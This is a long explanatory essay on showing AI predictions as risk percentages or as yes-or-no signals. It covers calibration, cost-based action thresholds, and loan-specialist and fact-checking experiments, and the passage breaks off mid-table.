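# Risk Percentages versus Yes-or-No Predictions in AI-Assisted Decisions

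## What a percentage tells a decision maker that a yes or no does not

In AI-assisted decision making, a model predicts an uncertain outcome and a person decides what to do about it. For example, a bank officer rules on a loan after seeing a repayment forecast, or a doctor decides whether to refer a patient after software has estimated the risk of cancer. The prediction can be shown as a *probability score*, which is the estimated chance, from 0 to 100%, that the outcome will occur ("63% likely to repay"), or as a *binary prediction*, which has only two possible values ("will repay" or "will not repay").

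A percentage contains more information than a yes or no, but people may find a number on its own harder to interpret and act on. Researchers have therefore compared the two formats, for instance by giving loan specialists either the percentage chance that a loan would be repaid or a yes-or-no prediction. Interpreting these comparisons requires some statistics and decision theory.

### How a score becomes a yes or a no

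A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, and most classifiers compute a number first. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, multiplies each fact about a loan applicant (income, debts, missed payments) by a weight that reflects past loans. It adds the results into a total, z, and converts z to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of 0 becomes 50%, and 0.53 becomes 63%.

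The yes or no comes from a separate step, after the percentage has been estimated. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses the weather as an example. Estimating how likely it is to rain tomorrow is a statistical problem, while choosing whether to take an umbrella is a decision problem. To turn the estimate into a yes or no, the software applies a *cut-off*, the score at which the answer changes. The library's default is 50%, but there is no statistical reason to prefer that value, and in the guide's insurance example the best cut-off is about 2%.

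*Coarsening* means replacing a fine-grained score with a few levels, so that different scores produce the same message. With a cut-off at 50%, applicants with a 51% and a 99% predicted chance of repaying are both labelled "will repay", while applicants at 49% and 51% get opposite labels even though their scores are nearly equal.

### Calibration

A decision maker can rely on a percentage only if it is *calibrated*, which means that the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Suppose a bank's model gives each of 200 applicants a 70% chance of repaying a loan. If the model is calibrated, about 140 of them will repay. If only 110 do, the group's actual repayment rate is 55%, and a loan officer who trusts the 70% figure will lend too freely.

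Scores can be too extreme or too cautious, depending on the type of model. As scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* explains, naive Bayes classifiers tend to push scores towards 0 or 100% because they treat overlapping facts as independent evidence. Random forests rarely get near either end because they average many decision trees, and the average can be 0 only if every tree gives 0. Developers can often correct these errors with a second, smaller model that maps raw scores to how often the outcome occurs in fresh data.

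Some calibration errors don't affect a yes-or-no prediction. If a model gives a 95% chance of repayment to applicants who repay 75% of the time, a 50% cut-off produces the same label as the true rate would, so the error can mislead only a person who sees the percentage. Calibration alone also doesn't make a score useful. If 80% of all applicants repay, a model that gives every applicant 80% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a lender choose among them.

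### The action threshold

How high a risk has to be before someone should act depends on what the two possible errors cost. Take an outcome that occurs with probability p, and an action (a referral, an inspection) that is worth taking only if it does occur. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Acting is therefore the better choice when

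p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*. If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. At a 30% risk, the average harm is 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 from holding back and 0.70 × 1 = 0.7 from acting, so the person should act. A yes-or-no flag with a 50% cut-off would stay off, as it would at a 2% risk.

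It can be rational to act on something that probably won't happen, and Elkan (2001) treats this as the essence of the subject in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. A bank, for example, can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. On those figures, the right cut-off depends on the size of the payment. The bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, but a $50 payment only once it passes about 23%.

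*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through a medical example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It assigns a harm of 95 to a missed cancer, 15 to a cancer that doctors find and treat (some of these patients still die or fall severely ill), and 5 to needless surgery. Finding a cancer therefore avoids 95 − 15 = 80 units of harm, and the risk threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. In the paper's data, where 41% of the tumours were malignant, a 6% cut-off caught 98% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 39% of the benign tumours, while a 50% cut-off caught 76% and wrongly flagged 10%. For every 1,000 patients, raising the cut-off from 6% to 50% would spare about 170 women a false alarm but miss about 90 more cancers.

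Official thresholds can be lower still. The guideline for urgent cancer referral in England and Wales has used 3% since 2015, down from 5%. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025) show in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* that a positive test result can hide which side of the threshold a patient is on. Women who test positive on CA125, a blood test for ovarian cancer, have an average risk of 9%, well above the 3% threshold. But that average includes everyone above the test's cut-off, and a woman exactly at the cut-off has a risk of about 1%.

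A percentage adds nothing to a yes or no in one situation, when the cut-off exactly matches the user's own threshold for acting, the stakes are the same in every case, and the user has no information that the model lacks. Following the yes or no then already leads to the best decision.

### Blackwell's result

The extra detail in a percentage cannot harm an ideally rational user, by a result that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) treats a source of information A as more informative than a source B if, in every decision problem, a user can attain with A any expected loss attainable with B. A percentage is more informative in this sense than any yes or no made from it with a cut-off, because someone who has the percentage can apply the cut-off, ignore the number and act exactly as if they had received only the yes or no.

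(This holds only when both messages come from the same score. A yes or no from a good model can easily beat a percentage from a bad one.)

Rationality is a strong assumption here. A rational user knows how often the outcome follows each signal, revises beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence), picks the action with the best expected payoff, and does all this without effort. So if people make worse decisions with a percentage than with the yes or no derived from it, the cause must be how they process the percentage, which includes misjudging how far to trust it.

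Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studies people who systematically distort the correct probability. Within that class, only Bayes' rule guarantees that more information never hurts in any decision and helps in at least some, so real people can lose this guarantee through even mild errors.

Whitmeyer gives an example of *under-response*, which means changing one's view less than the information warrants. A person starts out thinking an outcome has a 50% chance and can take an action that gains 20 if it occurs and loses 30 if it does not, so acting is worthwhile only above 60%. A coarse signal moves the correct probability to 0 one time in three and to 75% otherwise. A finer signal splits the 75% message into two equally common ones, 62.5% and 87.5%. A rational user acts on both of these messages, since both exceed 60%, and so gains 5 on average with either signal.

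Someone who moves only half as far from 50% as the evidence warrants treats 75% as 62.5%. That is still enough to act on, so the coarse signal still yields an average of 5. But with the finer signal, the same person treats 62.5% as about 56% and holds back when acting would have been the better choice, so the average falls to about 4.6. The loss is small, and someone who under-responds never does worse than with no information, though someone who over-responds can. Still, the two-level signal does better here than the three-level one, even though the person understands what a percentage means.

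### Reasons to expect help, and reasons to expect trouble

A percentage lets people decide for themselves how to weigh each kind of error, and it also shows which predictions are uncertain. This matters most when the person has information the model did not use. Suppose a loan officer learns that an applicant has just lost a job, and that such news is three times as common among people who later default as among people who repay. If the model's estimate does not already reflect the news in some other form, Bayes' rule divides the odds of repayment by three. An applicant with a 97% chance of repaying drops to about 92%, while one with a 55% chance drops to about 29%. Both were originally labeled "will repay", so an officer who saw only that label could not tell which one to reconsider.

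Few loan officers do this arithmetic, and often nobody knows how the model's evidence overlaps with the person's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that any new information in the AI's signal is useful when the relation between the two sources is known. When that relation is uncertain, the person needs some assurance that the new part of the signal is related to the truth in a known direction, and combining the two sources is sure to help in considerably fewer situations.

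In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged whether people in photographs were older or younger than 21, then revised their judgments after seeing AI recommendations. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, a gain of 4.4 percentage points. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so adopting its answers would have raised their accuracy by 14.5 points. Participants therefore responded far too little to the recommendations, but the figures are not evidence against percentages in particular, since people might discount a plain yes just as much.

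Calibration does not fully solve the problem of combining a model's percentage with a person's own judgment. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) considers people who weigh a model's confidence against their own and follow a sensible-looking rule of leaning further towards yes as either confidence rises. The paper proves that a model's confidence values can be perfectly calibrated and still make every rule of this kind fall short of the best possible one. Converting the percentage to a yes or no does not fix this, because a cut-off only removes detail from the same score.

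A decision maker can also misjudge the percentage. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes a hypothetical loan manager who underweights high probabilities and treats an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%. If the bank should lend when the chance is above 70%, this manager turns down a good loan that they might have approved if the algorithm had displayed only "approve." The algorithm could display 94%, which the manager would treat as 80%, but that figure would no longer be calibrated and would mislead anyone who interprets percentages accurately.

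Finally, a decision maker who is given a percentage has to choose the threshold for acting on it, which takes thought and time. Wynants and colleagues mostly favour continuous risks, but they make an exception for emergency medicine and other settings with little time for deliberation, where risk groups tied to a recommended treatment make decisions easier. They see a need for individual percentages in counselling, where a couple who have trouble conceiving can use a personal estimate of their chance of pregnancy and decide for themselves what chance is worth pursuing.

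### What an experiment can vary

A percentage message and a yes-or-no message can differ in several ways at once. The table shows five messages that a bank's software might display about one applicant.

| Message | Possible levels | Numbers or words | Implied action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "63% likely to repay" | 101, in whole percentages | number | none |
| "In the stronger of two groups, where 81% repay" | 2 | mostly number | none |
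| "Medium risk" (of low, medium, high) | 3 | words | vague |
| "Will repay" | 2 | words | suggests approval |
| "Approve" | 2 | words | explicit |

An experiment that compares "63% likely to repay" with "approve" varies the number of levels, whether the output is a number or a word, and whether it makes a recommendation. If people do better with one of them, we can't tell which difference was responsible. Comparing the top two rows comes much closer to testing the number of levels alone.

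Some systems combine the formats, as in "will repay, 63% confident". When there are only two possible outcomes, the confidence figure is the probability of the predicted outcome, so "will default, 70% confident" gives the same information as "30% likely to repay". The difference is that the reader sees the answer before the uncertainty.

Experiments also differ in the scale on which people see the model's output (the *display scale*) and the scale on which they must answer (the *response scale*). The two need not match. In the loan task of *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), participants playing bank officers saw a predicted likelihood of repayment but answered on a five-point scale of how likely they were to approve the loan. They lost 10 cents for an error at either end of the scale and 5 cents for an error one step in, and the midpoint carried no bonus or penalty. An answer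 of 4 therefore expresses both a decision and a degree of confidence in it.

Readers of the literature can easily confuse the scale on which people give their answers with the scale on which they see a prediction. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments in the field, remarks that a more fine-grained question could make it harder for people to assess and use a model's output. The remark concerns studies in which people answered on a scale from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10. It is plausible, but it doesn't directly support the idea that a prediction shown as a percentage is harder to use than one shown as a yes or no.

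The response scale also affects scoring. When people answer in percentages, researchers often score each answer as right or wrong by which side of 50% it falls on. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* does this and counts an answer of exactly 50% as half right. If good advice moves someone from 55% to 90%, their accuracy score stays the same even though they have learned something.

### What an experiment can measure

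Studies most often measure accuracy, which needs a point of comparison. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes two. The baseline is the performance of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. The *rational benchmark* is the performance of a decision maker who combines all the available information correctly. If the baseline is 76% and the benchmark is 86%, a format that raises people's accuracy from 76% to 78% has captured a fifth of the possible gain, which is more informative than the two-point increase alone. The participants who guessed ages reached 66.2%, about ten points below their baseline of 76.3%.

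This kind of benchmark is fair only if participants had the information they needed to reach it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that people must know how the study will score their choices and have some idea how the signals relate to outcomes. Researchers should then judge each choice by the information available at the time, not by how it turned out. Taking an umbrella on a good forecast of rain was right even if the day stayed dry. Of 39 studies that reported flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. When a paper concludes that people misused a percentage, it is therefore worth checking whether the researchers told them how errors would be penalized.

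Reliance is a separate outcome from accuracy. Many studies measure reliance as agreement with the AI, which also counts cases where the person would have given the same answer unaided. Guo and colleagues instead count how often people follow the AI when it contradicts their first judgment. They call it over-reliance when that rate is higher than the rational one and under-reliance when it is lower. More agreement is not always an improvement. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that showing people uncertainty information about individual tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model's answers raised agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%. This effect did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers, so there is little sign that people became more selective about when to agree.

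Researchers also record how long decisions take, how much effort they require, and which format people prefer. People may decide quickly and easily with a plain yes, and prefer it, but still make worse decisions. Fewer studies measure how well people later judge without the AI. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) did so by having 300 novices practise on images of blood cells with AI predictions in different formats, then judge new images on their own.

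## Loan specialists shown a repayment percentage or a yes-or-no signal

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 149 American loan specialists approve or deny applications from real borrowers. For some decisions the specialists saw a model's percentage chance that the applicant would repay on time, and for others only whether that percentage was above a cut-off. They made the most correct decisions with a yes-or-no signal that had a 50% cut-off. With cut-offs at 30% and 70% they did no better than with the percentage, so the result supports a yes-or-no signal with a well-placed cut-off but gives little support to yes-or-no signals in general.

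### How the experiment worked

The participants were loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years in the field. The researchers recruited about two thirds of them through LinkedIn and the job site Indeed, and the rest through the survey platform Prolific and the freelancing site Upwork. Each specialist made 10 practice decisions without AI, then 50 more in five blocks of ten. Each block used a different condition, in random order.

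The applications came from Home Credit, a multinational lender whose records show who repaid on time. Specialists saw eight facts about each applicant: the loan amount, the yearly payment, age, months in the current job, income and three credit scores. The researchers trained a model on data on 300,000 applicants and converted its scores to probabilities of repayment. The model ranks an applicant who repaid above one who did not about 79% of the time. It had access to every fact the specialists saw, and the researchers told them so in the instructions.

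In the percentage condition, specialists saw the model's score from 0 to 100. In the three yes-or-no conditions, they saw a message such as "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50", with the cut-off at 30, 50 or 70. In the remaining condition, they saw only the application.

In each case, the specialists gave a percentage chance of repayment and then decided whether to approve or deny the loan. In about four cases out of five, they also estimated the chance of repayment from the application alone, before seeing the model's output. This first estimate, the specialist's *own reading*, lets the researchers see how much weight people put on their own view.

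Specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision, whether they approved someone who repaid or denied someone who did not, so the action threshold was 50%. The researchers also told them what share of applicants repay, how well the model performs and their own results in the practice round. Comparing these specialists with a rational benchmark is therefore fair by the standard of Hullman and colleagues.

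For *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2024) registered their experiment months before running it, with accuracy as the main outcome. In their analysis plan, they named two main comparisons (the 50 cut-off against the percentage, and against no AI) and predicted that 50 would beat the other two cut-offs. Making that prediction in advance matters because researchers who test three cut-offs and pick the best one afterwards can easily find a winner by chance. Hoong and Dreyfuss originally planned to recruit 300 specialists but ended up with about half that number.

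### Accuracy in the five conditions

The adjusted figures in the table allow for the fact that some applications were easier to judge than others.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions | Difference from the 50 cut-off | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no, cut at 50 | 73.8% | | |
| Percentage | 69.8% | −4.0 points | −2.9 points |
| Yes or no, cut at 30 | 68.8% | −5.0 points | −4.0 points |
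| Application only | 67.8% | −6.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Yes or no, cut at 70 | 66.6% | −7.2 points | −5.8 points |

Someone who approved every applicant would have been right 66% of the time. Approving only those above 50 would have raised that to 82%, the rational benchmark. Showing specialists a yes-or-no signal with a cut-off at 50, instead of the percentage, closed about a third of the gap between their accuracy and the benchmark. Specialists in every condition did worse than the model would have done alone.

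The three yes-or-no signals averaged 69.7%, almost exactly the same as the result with the repayment percentage. On this evidence, a bank could not expect to gain anything by switching to yes-or-no signals without considering the cut-off.

The 30 and 70 cut-offs were partly at a disadvantage because they give less information relevant to the decision. Judging from the paper's accuracy tables, only about one application in nine scored 33 or lower, and none of those applicants repaid. A specialist who always followed the 30 message would have denied at most that ninth and been right at most about 77% of the time.

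The four-point advantage over the percentage has a standard error of 1.7 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 7.3. The adjusted estimate has a range of roughly 0.2 to 5.6. Both ranges appear to be calculated as if every decision were independent, although each specialist made 50 of them. The paper's regression statistics also imply that there were only about 50 different applications, shuffled among the conditions for each specialist. (The benchmarks of 66% and 82% would then be 33 and 41 applications out of 50.) How well a cut-off performs depends on how many applicants have scores near it, so a different set of applications could produce a larger or smaller gap.

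Partway through the experiment, the researchers amended their plan and began recruiting from Prolific with stricter screening. Among the 96 specialists from LinkedIn and Indeed alone, the 50 cut-off's unadjusted advantage over the percentage is still 4.0 points, but its adjusted advantage falls to 1.8, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute this to the smaller sample. That explains the wider margin of error, but the adjusted estimate also shrank by more than a third. The cut-off still beat the percentage in all five blocks, whether specialists saw it early or late, so it probably did help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

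### Why less detail can lead to better decisions

Most specialists approved applicants when their final estimate of repayment was above 50% and denied them when it was below, which was the choice the payments rewarded. They went wrong earlier, when forming that estimate. The model had already used everything in the application, so a rational specialist would have followed the score and ignored their own reading. But specialists who saw the percentage gave their own reading a lot of weight, and they often denied an applicant with a good score because the application looked weak to them.

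A hypothetical example shows how a cut-off might help. Suppose a loan specialist averages her own estimate with the model's score and approves the loan if the result is above 50. If all scores from 0 to 100 are equally common, a "yes" at the 50 cut-off means a score of 75 on average, and she treats it as a 75.

Ana applies for a loan. The model gives her a 58% chance of repaying, and the specialist's own reading is 40%.

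- With the percentage, the specialist averages 40 and 58, gets 49 and denies the loan. This decision has a 42% chance of being correct.
- With the yes, she averages 40 and 75, gets 57.5 and approves. This decision has a 58% chance of being correct.

Pooling helps here because it groups Ana's modest score with much higher ones. Her score of 58 is too low to overcome the specialist's doubts, but the group's average is high enough. The higher-scoring applicants mostly lose nothing, because the specialist would have approved them anyway.

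For an applicant named Ben, the same message does harm. The model gives him a 95% chance of repaying, but something in his application worries the specialist, and she puts the chance at 15%.

- With the percentage, she averages 15 and 95, gets 55 and approves, which has a 95% chance of being correct.
- With the yes, she averages 15 and 75, gets 45 and denies, which has a 5% chance of being correct.

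Pooling lowers expected accuracy by 90 points in Ben's case and raises it by 16 in Ana's. It improves accuracy overall only if cases like Ana's are about six times as common as cases like Ben's. That ratio is plausible in lending, where the model and the specialist use the same facts and rarely disagree so completely. But it depends on the applicants and the people judging them, and no theorem guarantees it.

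The results fit this account fairly well. The 50 cut-off helped most at middling scores, where the theory expects the largest benefit:

| Model's score | Application only | Percentage | Yes or no, cut at 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–33 | 80.7% correct | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| 34–66 | 60.9% | 57.8% | 66.3% |
| 67–100 | 70.1% | 75.1% | 77.8% |

For applicants with middle-range scores, specialists who saw the percentage were slightly less accurate than specialists with no AI. Specialists were more accurate with the yes-or-no signal than with the percentage because they approved more of the applicants who went on to repay, about 73% compared with 58%. They denied about 57% of the defaulters in both conditions.

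Specialists generally followed the 50 message when their own rating was between about 40 and 90, and overrode it when their rating was outside that range. For applicants they had rated at 33 or below, the message didn't improve their accuracy, which was 58% or 59% whether they saw the message, the percentage or no AI prediction.

Answers to a separate question about bicycles give some further support to the idea that pooling works by counteracting under-response. The researchers asked each specialist how likely a bicycle was to be defective after a human inspector had flagged it, and how likely if the flag came from an AI inspector with identical accuracy. The ratio of the two answers measures how much a person trusts a machine relative to a human. The 36 specialists with the highest ratios did about equally well with the percentage and the 50 cut-off (74.1% and 73.7%). The other 113 scored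 68.5% with the percentage and 75.3% with the cut-off, so the benefit appeared among people who gave the machine less weight.

Another possible explanation is that specialists followed "yes" because it looks like advice to approve, without thinking about which scores it covered. The 30 and 70 messages had the same wording and didn't help, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because advice based on a badly placed cut-off wouldn't help either. However, specialists did respond to the cut-off, approving more of the applicants with a "yes" at 70 than at 30. A condition that displayed "Yes, this applicant's AI score is 58, which is above 50" would have separated the two explanations. If specialists had done just as well with that message, the benefit would have come from the implied action, and there would be no need to hide the number.

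The conditions also differed in their background information. The instructions for the yes-or-no blocks described how the signal performs at its cut-off, while those for the percentage block gave the average scores of people who did and did not repay. Information about the signal's performance is easier to turn into a decision, which may account for some of the difference in results.

### Where to put the cut-off

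The paper's central theorem assumes that the software knows the specialist's own reading. Under that assumption, whenever bias makes the specialist start approving at the wrong score, the best possible message is a yes or no with a suitable cut-off, and it gives strictly better expected results than the percentage.

The theorem needs two assumptions about how people form beliefs. The first is that a higher score or a more favourable reading makes repayment seem more likely, with no sudden jumps. The second is that after a yes, which pools many scores, the specialist's belief is a weighted average of the beliefs they would hold after seeing each of those scores exactly, and that it rises smoothly as the cut-off rises. The weights can be wrong, so the assumption allows for considerable confusion, but it rules out someone who reacts more strongly to "above 50" than to a score of 100.

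The averaging specialist, whose own reading for Ben is 15, illustrates the proof. When she sees exact scores, she approves him only if his score is 85 or higher, although she should approve him at 50 or higher.

1. Replace the percentage with a yes or no cut at 85. Her decisions don't change, because she would have approved every applicant in the "yes" group and denied every applicant in the "no" group anyway.
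2. The average score in the "yes" group is now 92.5, which is more than she needs in order to approve. The software can therefore lower the cut-off a little and she will still follow it.
3. Each reduction adds applicants whom she ought to approve and would otherwise have denied. The software can keep going until the cut-off reaches 50 or she stops following a yes.

When her reading is 15, a cut-off of 70 makes the average "yes" 85 and leaves her exactly undecided, so the best cut-off is just above 70. She then approves Ben and everyone else above it, which is better than starting at 85 but still short of the ideal. When her reading is 40, as it is for Ana, the cut-off can drop to 50, and she makes the rational decision at every score.

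The paper applies the theorem to people who give the model too much or too little weight. If they give it too much, a well-placed cut-off can always make their decisions match the rational benchmark. A cut-off also always helps people who give the model too little weight, but it can make their decisions match the benchmark only if they don't underweight the model too severely.

In most workplaces the software has no access to the specialist's own view of each application, so it has to use one cut-off for everyone. The theorem then no longer guarantees an improvement over showing the percentage, since the same cut-off that helps with Ana does harm with Ben. Dreyfuss and Hoong can show roughly where the best single cut-off lies. It is close to what they call the *AI-only boundary*, the score above which approval would be the better choice for someone who knew only the score. If correct approvals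 and denials are rewarded equally, that score is 50%. If a bad loan cost four times as much as a good loan earned, it would be 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

Suppose a bank lowers the cut-off from 50 to 45. Applicants between 45 and 50 now get a yes, and specialists who follow the message approve them, which is a mistake on average. A yes also becomes slightly weaker evidence of a good applicant, and a no becomes slightly stronger evidence of a bad one, which could change who follows the message. But few people would treat a cut-off of 45 very differently from one of 50, so this second effect is usually small and there is little to gain from moving the cut-off away from 50.

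The result assumes that small shifts in the cut-off change few people's willingness to follow it, and that expected performance rises to a single peak as the cut-off moves and then falls. It also assumes that the cases in which people follow the cut-off are similar on average to the rest, which is always true when people know nothing that the model does not, as in this experiment. The prediction that a cut-off of 50 would be best came from this result, and the data supported it.

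The invented specialist also makes mistakes at the other cut-offs. At 70, Ana's 58 becomes a "no". The average score below 70 is 35, so the specialist denies her even more firmly than before. At 30, the specialist wrongly approves some weaker applicants. Suppose an applicant's score is 42 and the specialist's own reading is 45. If she saw the percentage, she would correctly deny the loan. But she sees only a "yes", and the average score above 30 is 65, which brings her estimate to 55, so she approves.

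### Different cut-offs for different specialists

Loan specialists vary in how readily they approve loans and how far they trust a model, so the best cut-off may vary between them. A reluctant specialist may approve only after a strong yes, which requires a high cut-off, while one who approves almost everybody may refuse only after a strong no, which requires a low one.

Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate these tendencies with a statistical model of each specialist's past decisions. The model adds the person's general readiness to approve, their own reading of the application, the AI's message multiplied by the weight they give it, and random noise. If the total is above zero, it predicts an approval. Each person made only ten decisions in each condition, too few to estimate these quantities for each person separately, so the method also draws on the behaviour of specialists with similar characteristics.

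The researchers then simulated how each specialist would judge 1,000 new applications under each cut-off. The simulation left 55% of the specialists at a cut-off of 50 and moved 30% to 70 and 15% to 30. It predicted that this would raise accuracy by 2.5 points over giving everyone a cut-off of 50.

That gain is a forecast from a fitted model, and it could shrink if people's tendencies change over time or if ten decisions are a poor guide to them. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment to test it with 200 to 300 loan specialists. First-stage decisions determine each person's cut-off. In the second stage, half of the participants get their personal cut-off, a quarter get the universal one and a quarter get whichever format did best on average in the first stage. The last group makes the test more demanding because personal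 cut-offs have to outperform the best single policy as well as the one based on the theory.

### Speed, preferences and who benefited

Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the 50 cut-off, about 3 seconds (7%) less than with the percentage. The difference is barely statistically significant, and the researchers had not designed the experiment to detect differences in time. A small saving could matter to a lender that handles thousands of applications, and here it came without a loss of accuracy.

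At the end, the specialists chose which assistant, if any, to use for two further decisions. Of these specialists, 69 chose the percentage, 45 chose the yes-or-no signal, and 35 chose no AI. Those who chose no AI were somewhat older, and 40% of them had never used AI before, compared with 17% of those who chose the percentage.

The specialists were not especially good at choosing what had worked for them. Half of those who had earned most with one of the yes-or-no signals asked for the percentage. Those who wanted a yes or no could set their own cut-off, and many set it above 50, closer to the cut-off that had produced the lowest accuracy. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that this is because loan specialists learn to look for clearly good applicants more than to weed out bad ones.

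The researchers also measured how much of the 10-cent bonus people would give up for each kind of help. Specialists who had chosen a yes or no would pay an average of 3.8 cents per decision for it. Those who had chosen the percentage would pay 2.5 cents for it but 3.1 cents for a yes or no, which is hard to reconcile with their choice. All these amounts were more than the help was worth. The 50 cut-off raised accuracy by 6 percentage points over no AI, which is worth 0.6 cents per decision, and even perfect use of the model would have been worth only about 1.4 cents. The answers show that many people wanted help, but they are a poor measure of each format's value.

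The paper also reports that men and less experienced specialists benefited more from AI, but these findings look fragile. After adjustment for the difficulty of the applications, the 50 cut-off improved accuracy over no AI by 9.5 points for men and 2.6 for women. Compared with the percentage, it improved accuracy by 4.8 points for men and 1.4 for women. In the simple averages, however, the gain over the percentage was larger for women (6.0 points) than for men (3.7).

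The paper reports that women and men had similar accuracy without AI, at 64% to 65%. That figure seems to come from the constant in a regression with a separate term for each application, which gives the expected accuracy on one reference application. Averaged over all applications, women were right 69.7% of the time without AI and men 65.3%. With the 50 cut-off, the two groups were almost equal at about 75%.

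The same problem affects the result for experience. The paper describes an 8-point gap without AI between specialists with fewer and more years in the job, but the simple averages are 67.4% and 68.5%. It also finds that, after adjustment, the less experienced gained more from the 50 cut-off (7.2 points against 3.7), but in the simple averages they gained less (6.2 against 8.3). A lender would be unwise to assign formats by gender or experience on this evidence.

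### When specialists know more than the model

In the experiment, the specialists knew nothing useful that the model did not, and the cut-off of 50 was also their action threshold for every loan. This is the only situation in which a percentage is no more useful to a rational user than a yes or no.

*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) identifies when a well-meaning sender can lead a biased reader to the best possible decisions by grouping information into categories. The categories have to be "safe", meaning the reader takes the right action in each one despite the bias, and "lossless", meaning the grouping keeps the full value of the information. In the loan experiment, the 50 cut-off was lossless. It is also safe for the invented specialist as long as her own reading is between 25 and 75, but it fails with Ben because her reading of him is outside that range. Braghieri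 also proves that a biased person's errors are hardest to correct this way in the decisions where information is most valuable to a rational person.

A cut-off starts to discard useful information once the specialist has useful information of their own. If they learn of a lost job that divides the odds of repayment by three, as in the earlier example, they should deny an applicant with a score between 50 and 75 but still approve one above 75. They cannot distinguish these applicants if they see only a yes for every score above 50.

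Real loan officers may often be in this position. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored American mortgage companies, run underwriting systems that sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". The lender still has to check the borrower's documents and remains liable for loans that break the rules. An officer who finds a problem in those documents would want to know whether the application had passed easily or barely.

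Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that models increasingly have access to everything the human sees, which would make their experiment realistic. But if the human adds nothing, the most accurate policy is to let the model decide. In this experiment, the model alone would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 73.8% for specialists shown the best signal. The case for showing a yes-or-no signal is therefore strongest where the law or company policy requires a person to decide even though that person has nothing to add.

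Unequal costs are easier to handle if the bank knows them, because it can adjust the cut-off to match, loan by loan if necessary. If only the officer knows them, for instance because the borrower has offered extra security, the bank can't choose the right cut-off in advance and the officer needs the percentage.

In July 2025, the researchers were planning further experiments on a harder case, in which specialists have information that the model lacks, such as an interview. The result may not hold for every task, since Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found no benefit from coarsening when online participants checked facts with AI help.

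## Fact-checkers shown a full percentage scale or three levels

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked members of the public to judge whether statements were true or false with help from an AI model. Participants were right 72.3% of the time when they saw the model's exact percentage and 72.5% of the time when they saw one of only three percentages. The simpler display made no measurable difference, whereas the loan specialists did better with a yes-or-no signal with a cutoff of 50. The most likely reason is that the fact-checkers could look things up and often found information the model did not have. But the experiments also differ in the number of levels, the wording and the participants.

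### How the experiment worked

The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia passages and tables. Other annotators then labelled the claims true or false. After removing unclear and ungrammatical claims, the researchers had 41,969 statements, of which 65.4% were true. The labels contain some errors. When the researchers checked 50 statements themselves, they disagreed with three labels and could not settle another three.

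The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024. For each statement, the researchers asked it "true or false" and recorded the probability it assigned to each word as the start of its answer. They sorted these raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its bin, so the percentages were calibrated.

The model had no internet access, but the participants did, and every screen included a link to a Google search on the statement's subject. In the first stage, participants reported using outside sources for 64% of statements.

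Participants answered by moving a slider to the percentage chance that the statement was true. The researchers counted any answer above 50% as "true" and the rest as "false". Participants then saw the correct answer, so they could learn how much to trust the AI. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate percentages also improved their odds of winning $20 in a lottery. Before starting, they learned what share of the statements was true and answered questions that tested whether they understood calibration.

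In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the exact percentage. The researchers used these data to predict how well people would do under other policies for sharing the AI's assessments. In September they tested five such policies on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under every policy, in random order.

### Predicting accuracy from a single curve

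The predictions are based on a function, V(x), the share of statements people classify correctly when they see the percentage x. The table compares some first-stage estimates of V with the accuracy people would have reached by simply following the AI.

| Percentage shown | People's accuracy, V(x) | Accuracy from following the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
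| 81% | 79% | 81% |

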